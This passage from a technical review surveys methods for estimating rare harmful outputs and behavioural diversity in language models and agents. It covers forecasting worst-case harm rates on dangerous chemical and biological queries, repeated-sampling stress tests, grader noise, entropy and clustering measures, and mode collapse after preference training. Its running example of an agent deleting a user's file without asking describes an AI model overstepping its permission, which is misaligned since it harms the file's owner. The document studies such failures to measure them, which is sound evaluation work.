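The main experiment covered requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four Claude models from 2024, two of them base models. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest rate 86% of the time. Over all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

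Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful text, which researchers can compute directly from the token probabilities. That probability excludes answers that give the same information in different words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled answers instead, and its forecasts of whether the highest harm rate would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as testers did, only more of them. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when that assumption fails, as it will when attackers adapt to a model. The method seems much more promising for ordinary use, where a developer can draw test queries from past traffic.

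### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater proposes the more direct approach of sampling the same prompts repeatedly and counting failures. The method, called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), is modeled on how engineers expose electronics to heat and vibration so that faults appear sooner. The study used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public AI safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered each prompt up to 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, Broadwater ran a conventional shallow test with three answers per prompt at temperature 0.

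A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labelled every answer. Under Broadwater's rule that an answer fails unless it is both safe and coherent, an answer to a harmful request had to refuse explicitly to pass, even if it gave no dangerous instructions. Two models that looked almost identical in the shallow test came apart at temperature 0:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the shallow test (maximum 1) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
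| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS overall and gave harmful answers 4.3 times as often. If missing refusals count as failures but gibberish doesn't, Gemma failed 11 times as often. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were broken text rather than dangerous advice.

Depth alone can't explain the separation, although the study attributes it to depth. The shallow test gave 1 point to a safe answer, half a point to a missing refusal and nothing to the rest. On that scale, the labels from the repeated test average about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the shallow scores. Three answers per prompt should give the same average as 100, apart from random error, and Gemma's gap of 0.1 is too large to be random. The two tests probably differed in some other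 way, perhaps in how the judge scored the answers.

Broadwater reports that the estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This is enough for failure rates of several per cent, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 answers with no failures. At the study's prices, generating and judging 50 answers to each of 225 prompts cost $0.95. The 30,000 samples needed for a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 failure would cost about $2.50 for one prompt and about $230 for all 90. Larger models would cost more, and long agent runs would cost even more.

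### Randomness in the grader

All these methods need a grader to decide which answers are harmful. The grader is usually another language model, and its verdicts may also be sampled. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined an open-source safety test suite from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code didn't set a temperature for the grader, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Verdicts on answers near the boundary between pass and fail changed when Tamba reran the same test, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item over 20 runs.

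Setting the temperature to 0, so that the grader could choose only its top token, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. One or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict. Seven items chosen for being borderline are weak evidence of how often graders change their verdicts in general, but a pass or fail decision is most likely to depend on items like these.

Temperature affects a judge's average scores less than its individual scores. In a test from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between average scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that sampling at temperature 0.7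 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated gradings, depending on the judge, but hardly changed how strict each judge was on average.

A search for rare failures gets little of this protection because it depends on individual verdicts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. After 1,000 samples per prompt, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of prompts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

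Grading the flagged answers again removes most errors that come from the grader's own sampling, and it takes little compute because few answers are flagged. It doesn't help with an answer that the grader misjudges every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that judges had consistent biases of this kind, and that repeated grading only measured them more precisely. Someone therefore has to check the flagged answers by another method, such as reading them.

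## How to measure the diversity of wording, meaning and action

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and a tester runs this request ten times from the same starting point. In nine runs the agent deletes the same file, and in the tenth it asks for permission first. No two transcripts share a sentence. As text, the runs are as varied as ten runs can be, with an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. As outcomes, they are a nine-to-one split:

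H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The second figure matters more to the owner of the file, but many common measures of diversity are closer to the first.

### Measures of wording

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, calculated at each step and averaged over the answer, in bits per token. It takes little compute but requires the logits, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

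Token entropy can mislead because it mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. An agent that is certain to delete the file may still be uncertain whether to write "I removed" or "I deleted". Token entropy can also hide uncertainty about the action, which is a more serious error. If one token determines whether the agent deletes the file or asks, with a 90–10 split, it adds only 0.47 bits to the transcript's total entropy. Over 500 tokens, that raises the average by less than 0.001 bits per token.

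Two older measures use only the text. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-word sequences, counting repeats. Ten copies of one answer score at most 0.1, and ten answers with no repeated sequences score 1. Longer answers tend to score lower because common phrases recur. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, which scores machine translations by the word sequences they share with reference translations. It is the average BLEU score of each answer against all the others, so a high score means the answers share much of their wording and diversity is low.

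Both measures would rate the ten transcripts as highly diverse. They can also miss a real difference, since "I deleted the file" and "I never deleted the file" share most of their words. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU and similar scores diverged from human judgement of whether two answers were meaningfully different.

### Measures of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers is a simple measure of how alike the answers are.

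The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, turns these similarities into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, the researcher puts the similarities in an n-by-n table, divides by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ, which add up to one. The score is then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, if they have nothing in common. If the nine deletions had a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the request for permission, the ten transcripts would score 1.38.

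Real embeddings rarely separate outcomes so cleanly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. The average cosine similarity between the contradictory versions was 0.91. At that similarity, two answers that can't both be true have a Vendi score of 1.2 instead of 2.

Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups before measuring anything. The researcher samples several answers and compares them using an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. An answer joins an existing cluster if it and a member of that cluster each entail the other, and otherwise starts a new one. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) then adds up the probabilities of the texts in each cluster c and takes the entropy over clusters:

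SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

When token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each cluster can estimate p(c | x). If the clustering is correct, the ten transcripts have a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the entailment model puts every transcript in its own cluster, the entropy is 3.3 bits, and if it puts them all in one cluster, the entropy is zero.

Grouping answers by entailment often produces too many clusters. Hoche and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to the same question, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital of France, and the entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate explanations of heating ice that failed the entailment test because they presented the information in a different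 order. The paper proposes average cosine similarity instead, which avoids this error but may score contradictory answers as similar.

Agent transcripts are probably even harder to cluster. If two runs delete the same file after looking in different folders, their transcripts don't entail each other, because each contains details the other lacks. A tester would have to extract the outcome from each transcript first and cluster only the outcomes.

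Even for ordinary answers, automatic clusters don't fully match human ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clusters from entailment models, a language model and embeddings with groups a person had labelled. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match), depending on the method and the measure of agreement.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Substituting it into existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. The tests used questions with factual answers, so it isn't clear that the encoder would work for plans or actions.

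Entropy doesn't measure risk, even when the clusters are perfect. An agent that deletes the file in one run out of ten has the same outcome entropy as one that deletes it in nine out of ten. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0015 bits, however harmful it is, while an even choice between two harmless options adds a full bit. A report therefore has to give the harm rate alongside the entropy.

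### Counts of distinct useful answers

Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers, such as a request for a riddle or an African capital. A classifier sorts k samples into classes of equivalent answers, and the score, distinct_k, is the number of classes.

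The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained the classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time, and these errors were independent, it would count ten equivalent answers as about two distinct ones on average. Three of the tested models scored below two, so its error rate for near-identical answers is probably below 21%. Small differences between models' scores are still weak evidence that one model's answers are more diverse than another's.

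A plain count also includes bad answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, 6.7 out of ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second score for both novelty and quality. A reward model rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and repeats get no value. The score also assumes that the user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one. A model that gave the same answer ten times would score 1.8 if that answer was rated 8, while ten different answers rated 8 would score 8. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.8, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 3.8 with only 3.0 distinct answers. These models are now old, but counting distinct answers would have the same problem with newer ones.

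For safety purposes, distinct_k has two further weaknesses. It ignores how common each class is, so it counts two answers for both the nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split. Its definition of equivalence also suits stories better than file operations, where a changed name may mean that the agent deleted the wrong file.

### Higher token entropy with less useful diversity

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure useful diversity by how much extra attempts help. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this approach to compare two training methods, GRPO and self-distillation. GRPO is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In self-distillation, one copy of the model sees a correct answer and scores every token of a second copy's attempt, and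 the second copy learns to match those scores. The self-distillation version in this table used three correct answers per problem where available.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Self-distillation | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Averaged over four sets of science questions, self-distillation gave better first attempts, but 15 more attempts added only 5.1 percentage points for Qwen3, compared with 11.7 after GRPO. Token entropy was higher after self-distillation, so anyone monitoring it alone would have picked the wrong model as more diverse.

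Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, conclude that entropy is not a valid proxy for diversity. The Qwen3 figures compare two models trained in different ways, but Robert and Qader describe them as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@16, as if they were measured before and after training.

In a second experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through a graph and counted the kinds of node, such as birds or fruits, that 64 sampled paths passed through. Self-distillation did lower both measures together, as expected, giving the lowest token entropy and the fewest kinds of node. But adding a diversity reward to GRPO clearly increased the variety of paths, and token entropy didn't reflect the increase. So token entropy sometimes tracks useful diversity, but a developer can't know when without measuring that diversity separately.

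Pass@k is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when a model guesses. The science questions were multiple choice, and with four options, guessing would give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. Some of GRPO's larger gain may therefore have come from guesses that varied more, rather than from a wider range of sound approaches. The graph task is better evidence, since a random path is unlikely to be valid.

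### RAGEN-2 and template collapse

All these measures compare answers to the same prompt. They can't show whether the model's reasoning has anything to do with that prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, address this with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the context and Z is the reasoning that the model writes before acting. H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning with all contexts pooled, and H(Z | X) is the entropy within each context, averaged over contexts. Their difference is the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much about the context can be inferred from the reasoning.

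If eight equally common contexts each have their own four equally likely lines of reasoning, there are 32 lines in total. The total entropy is 5 bits, made up of 3 bits of mutual information between context and reasoning and 2 bits of entropy within each context. If all eight contexts share the same four lines, the entropy within each context is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is 0 and the total falls to 2 bits, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the context. Wang and colleagues call this "template collapse". They distinguish it from "compressed reasoning", which varies little within a context but still depends on it. Developers may want compressed reasoning in an agent that handles files or money.

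Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it by matching reasoning to prompts. They take a batch of prompts and the model's reasoning for each, then calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would have been under every prompt in the batch. If the prompt that produced the reasoning usually gives it the highest probability, the reasoning depends on the prompt. With 64 prompts, random matching would succeed 1.56% of the time, so the measure has a clear zero point, which most diversity measures lack.

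The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B as an agent on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, navigation and mathematics. Matching accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy within a context stayed high. Across training runs, the best mutual-information measure correlated at +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. This is good evidence against relying on entropy. It is weaker evidence that mutual information would work for a frontier model, because the correlation is moderate and the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters.

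Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which every attempt gets about the same reward. The model learns little about the task from these prompts, so the update comes mostly from the parts of the training objective that apply equally to all prompts. Leaving out the prompts with the least variation in reward raised the main model's success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9% and improved the average score in every configuration tested.

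Matching reasoning to its source prompt can also be misleading. Reasoning that copies a name or number from the prompt and then follows a template is easy to match, even if the copied detail has no effect on what the agent does.

The same identity holds with harmful outcomes in place of reasoning. The two models described earlier both have an average harm rate of 1%, but one has that rate in every context, while the other always produces a harmful outcome in one context out of a hundred and never in the rest. Total outcome entropy is 0.08 bits for both. All of it is variation within a context for the first model and mutual information between context and outcome for the second, where the context determines the outcome.

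### Measures of what agents do

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that agents did similar things across repeated runs but described them differently, much as in the disk-space example. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 over pairs of runs. To calculate it, the study counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, divides that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency, the share of the details passed to the tools that two runs have in common at the same step, averaged 0.69. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

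The study calls variation in arguments benign because it had no significant correlation with success. By contrast, tasks with more consistent tool sequences had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in arguments may be benign for search terms and the wording of emails, but assuming so would be dangerous for file deletion, where the tool name is the same whether the agent deletes an old log or someone's only copy of a thesis. The argument score also compares runs step by step, so one extra search at the start can make two otherwise identical runs look different from then on.

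Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted distinct action sequences instead. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, using tools to search for and read documents. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2, with the other two models in between. More consistent runs tended to be correct, but between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model, had at most two sequences and a wrong majority answer. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so Claude's mistakes were more often repeatable.

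A third measure follows disagreement through a whole run. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two runs from the same state and compare their actions turn by turn. A pair of actions scores 0 if each entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure is the expected total, with later turns counting for less:

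U(s, s) = E[Σ_t γ^t × d(a_t, a′_t)]

Here, s is the shared starting state, a_t and a′_t are the two runs' actions at turn t, d is their disagreement score, and γ is a number below 1. A small network trained to predict this total from the conversation so far gives a warning before the run ends. But an agent that deletes the file every time gets a perfect score of 0, because its runs don't disagree.

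Abichandani and colleagues also tested whether training a model for low token entropy makes its behaviour more consistent. They measured how much the speed of progress on a task varied between runs, relative to its average. On one benchmark, variation fell by 43.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and rose by 32.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On the other, it rose by 3.9% for the smaller model and fell by 3.7% for the larger one. Each benchmark had only eight test tasks, so the individual figures are rough, but they don't support the idea that low token entropy makes agents more consistent.

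### Measuring harmful outcomes

These three studies compare actions directly, but on harmless tasks, and none of their scores, as defined, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A tester measuring how consistently an agent does harm would have to adapt their methods.

The tester should list the possible outcomes before the first run and define each one by the state of the environment afterwards, such as which files exist and which messages went out, rather than by the agent's own account. The measured entropy also depends on how detailed the list is. If an agent deletes a different file in each of nine runs and asks first in a tenth, the entropy is 0.47 bits over "deleted something" and "asked first", but 3.3 bits over the specific results. A developer needs the more detailed list to find out whether copies fail in the same way, but the coarser list is enough to measure the harm rate.

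Every run also has to start from the same state. If the first run deletes the file and nobody restores it, the second run faces a different problem. Mehta likewise notes that runs are no longer independent if they share a database that earlier runs have changed. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If nine of ten runs delete the file, the 95% confidence interval for the true deletion rate is about 56% to 99.7%, which corresponds to an outcome entropy from 0.99 bits down to 0.03 bits.

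Agreement between runs means little without a baseline. Suppose an agent runs ten times from the same starting state and deletes a file in nine of those runs. Both runs delete the file in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so agreement is 80%. The tester can get a baseline by pairing runs that began from different states. If the agent deletes something in half of all runs, those pairs agree 50% of the time, and the 80% shows that the starting state strongly affects what the agent does. If the agent deletes something in 90% of runs whatever the state, those pairs agree 82% of the time, and the 80% is no more than chance would produce.

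## Why preference training makes answers more alike

Preference training tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, an effect researchers call mode collapse. Reports of it go back at least to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus published one that *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites.

The effect depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2023) found RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions.

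Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared book reviews and programs written by language models with those written by people. For 742 books, the average sentiment of human reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while most of the averages for Llama-2-chat were above 0.85. Changing the temperature, the top-p limit or the prompt didn't restore the human range. The models' programs also used fewer kinds of algorithm than the human programs, although they were more often correct and efficient. Wu and colleagues suspected that alignment training caused the narrowing, and warned that companies relying on similar code could end up with the same security flaws.

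### The optimum of preference training

RLHF gives each answer y to a context x a reward r(x, y), which is a prediction of how highly judges would rate it. Training for reward alone would put all the probability on the top-rated answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. If π is the trained model's distribution and π_ref is the reference model's, training tries to maximise:

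J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) × r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over answers sampled from π. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(π* / π_ref) + β ln Z. After substituting this for r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel:

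J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π*. DPO is designed to reach the same kind of optimum.

Under this formula, a slight preference can turn into near certainty. Suppose the reference model gives two jokes equal probability and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. The trained model tells the preferred joke 55% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.05. If the rewards are exactly equal, the split stays at 50–50 for any β. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty therefore doesn't have to reduce variety among equally rated answers.

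### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that equally good answers don't get equal ratings, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They model this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α measures how strongly raters favour text to which the base model gives a high probability. Since exp(α ln π_ref / β) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes:

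π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, and the most likely answers gain probability at the expense of the rest.

Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, which makes the power 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.93.

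This is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/3. If each joke were a single token, a user could undo the change by setting the temperature to 3, but this doesn't work with longer answers. In the earlier model, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A leads to ten equally likely endings while B leads to only one. The B answer is therefore the most likely whole answer, and the change increases its probability from 40% to 97%. Sampling the changed model at temperature 3 lowers that only to 76%.

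Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher average log-probability per token more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

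These results are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't reliably show how much it narrows a model's answers. The theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates of α use the average per token. For answers of equal length n, the power should then be 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and 200-token answers, the power is 1.03 instead of 7, equivalent to a temperature of 0.97 instead of 0.14, so the bias would hardly narrow the answers. Part of α may also be a reasonable preference for better writing, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or tone.

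### Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. The paper discusses 25 of these models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers. The average similarity between pairs of one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still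 scored above 0.8.

In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

They also collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. If reward models give different scores to equally good answers, the exponential in π* will amplify those differences, and variety will fall even without typicality bias. But a correlation usually drops when the ratings cover a narrower range, so some of the weaker agreement would occur with a good reward model too.

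### The re-examination

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged Jiang and colleagues' main claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models and twelve topics. They also reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

The repeat experiment did not support the two clusters. They came from a plot that reduces each embedding to two dimensions, and such plots kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the repeat experiment. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. A language model then read each answer about time and labelled what the answer compared time to.

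| Share of answers that mention | 15 models in the repeat | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. This corrects the original description, but when nine answers in ten mention a river, the answers are more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. The team also found that time was the least varied of the twelve topics when they measured similarity within each model, so it was an unusually favourable example for the original argument.

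Their criticism of the baseline is more damaging. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score well above two unrelated answers even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Two answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, can therefore pass the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence.

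Some of the effect remains. In the original experiment, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is still about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Average similarity within a model was 0.805 in the repeat experiment, close to the original result, so the measured repetition persists in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Nobody yet knows how this compares with people. The river of time is one of the oldest human metaphors, and a crowd of human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers. Another of the original statistics also lacks a comparison, in this case with 25 genuinely different writers. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models. That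 number would be one if the models' answers were completely separate and about 22 if they were completely mixed.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious: it calls the clusters "visually prominent regions" of the plot and acknowledges that unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline. Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open, naming pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. Neither paper can show that preference training is responsible, because neither compares the same model before and after it.

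### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee avoided the problems with embeddings by testing choices whose correct probabilities are known. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they mainly tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 200 separate calls per task at temperature 1. When instructed to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, the model output A every time. When instructed to output 1 or 5 with equal probability, it always output 1.

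Across seven such tasks, the model gave the same option in over 94% of calls. Swapping the percentages for A and B changed its answer to B, so its output did depend on the prompt. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%.

The cause is the large gap between the logits of the top two options, which ranged from 3.75 to over 16. At temperature 1, a 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Producing that split would take a temperature of about 4.4 for a gap of 3.75, and about 17 for a gap of 14. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which an option trailing by 14 still has a probability below 0.1%.

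Yet the same model could describe the distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues scored it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.03 when the model described the distribution, and between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, including step-by-step reasoning.

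Describing a distribution is easier for a model than sampling from it, particularly if the prompt gives the percentages. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys was harder because the model had to estimate how people had answered. When it played 100 different respondents, the average distance from the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the percentages in a single answer. In 57% of the respondent-question pairs that the researchers repeated, all 50 calls gave the same answer. Verbalized sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the difference between describing and sampling by asking the model to list several answers with their probabilities.

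Ordinary preference data can't easily teach a model to give answers in the right proportions. A judge who sees one answer, "A", can't tell whether the model would say A 70% of the time or always. If the judge has even a slight preference for A, the formula for π* moves the split towards A, and nothing in the ratings moves it back to 70–30.

### How much of the narrowing comes from preference training

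Two studies tested open model families at each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3 70B, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. Jang and colleagues measured how far the outputs of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, were from the requested probabilities.

| Latest training stage | Diversity of poems, Tulu 3 (higher is more varied) | Distance from target, OLMo 2 (lower is better) |
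|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 45.4% | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 0.321 |
| DPO | 10.8% | 0.411 |
| RLVR | – | 0.442 |

The preference stage, DPO, accounts for 29% of Tulu 3's loss of diversity up to that point and 44% of OLMo 2's total increase in distance. Supervised fine-tuning had already caused a large part of the change, and typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part. Some of the base model's diversity may have been useless, since base models often fail to follow instructions.

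Other comparisons suggest that the damage comes from training models to follow instructions, with or without preferences, rather than from additional training in general. Jang and colleagues found that the distance from the target rose from 0.20 in the base version of Mistral 7B to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version, whose published training process includes no RLHF. For a Qwen2.5 model, the distance was 0.20 in the base version, 0.17 after extra pretraining, mostly on code, and 0.54 in the instruction-tuned version. According to research reviewed by Skobelev and colleagues, the training stage that does the most damage varies between model families.

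### Models that vary too much

A model can also be more varied than the people it imitates. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. For long answers, which almost never match exactly, they use average similarity instead. Dividing the model's figure by the human figure gives a ratio that is above 1 if the model's answers are too alike and below 1 if they are too varied.

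Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a question and 10% answer no. The probability that two randomly chosen people agree is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that says yes 99% of the time has a collision probability of 0.98, and the ratio of that to the human figure is 1.2. A model that says yes 60% of the time has a collision probability of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.63, because it hasn't learned how strongly people agree.

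The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On survey questions, three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, showing clear mode collapse. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some programs were too alike and others were more varied than human solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

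There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

|C_human − C_model| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. So a model that matches the human distribution closely enough must also match its variety.

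This shows that post-training doesn't inevitably cause mode collapse, but preference training still might. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution in its data, so more data should bring it closer to that distribution. Preference training moves it toward π*, which generally differs from the distribution of human answers, and more ratings won't remove that difference. The models were also small. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a model gives the right answers, because a model that says yes 10% of the time has the same collision probability as people who say yes 90% of the time.

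### Consequences for harmful answers

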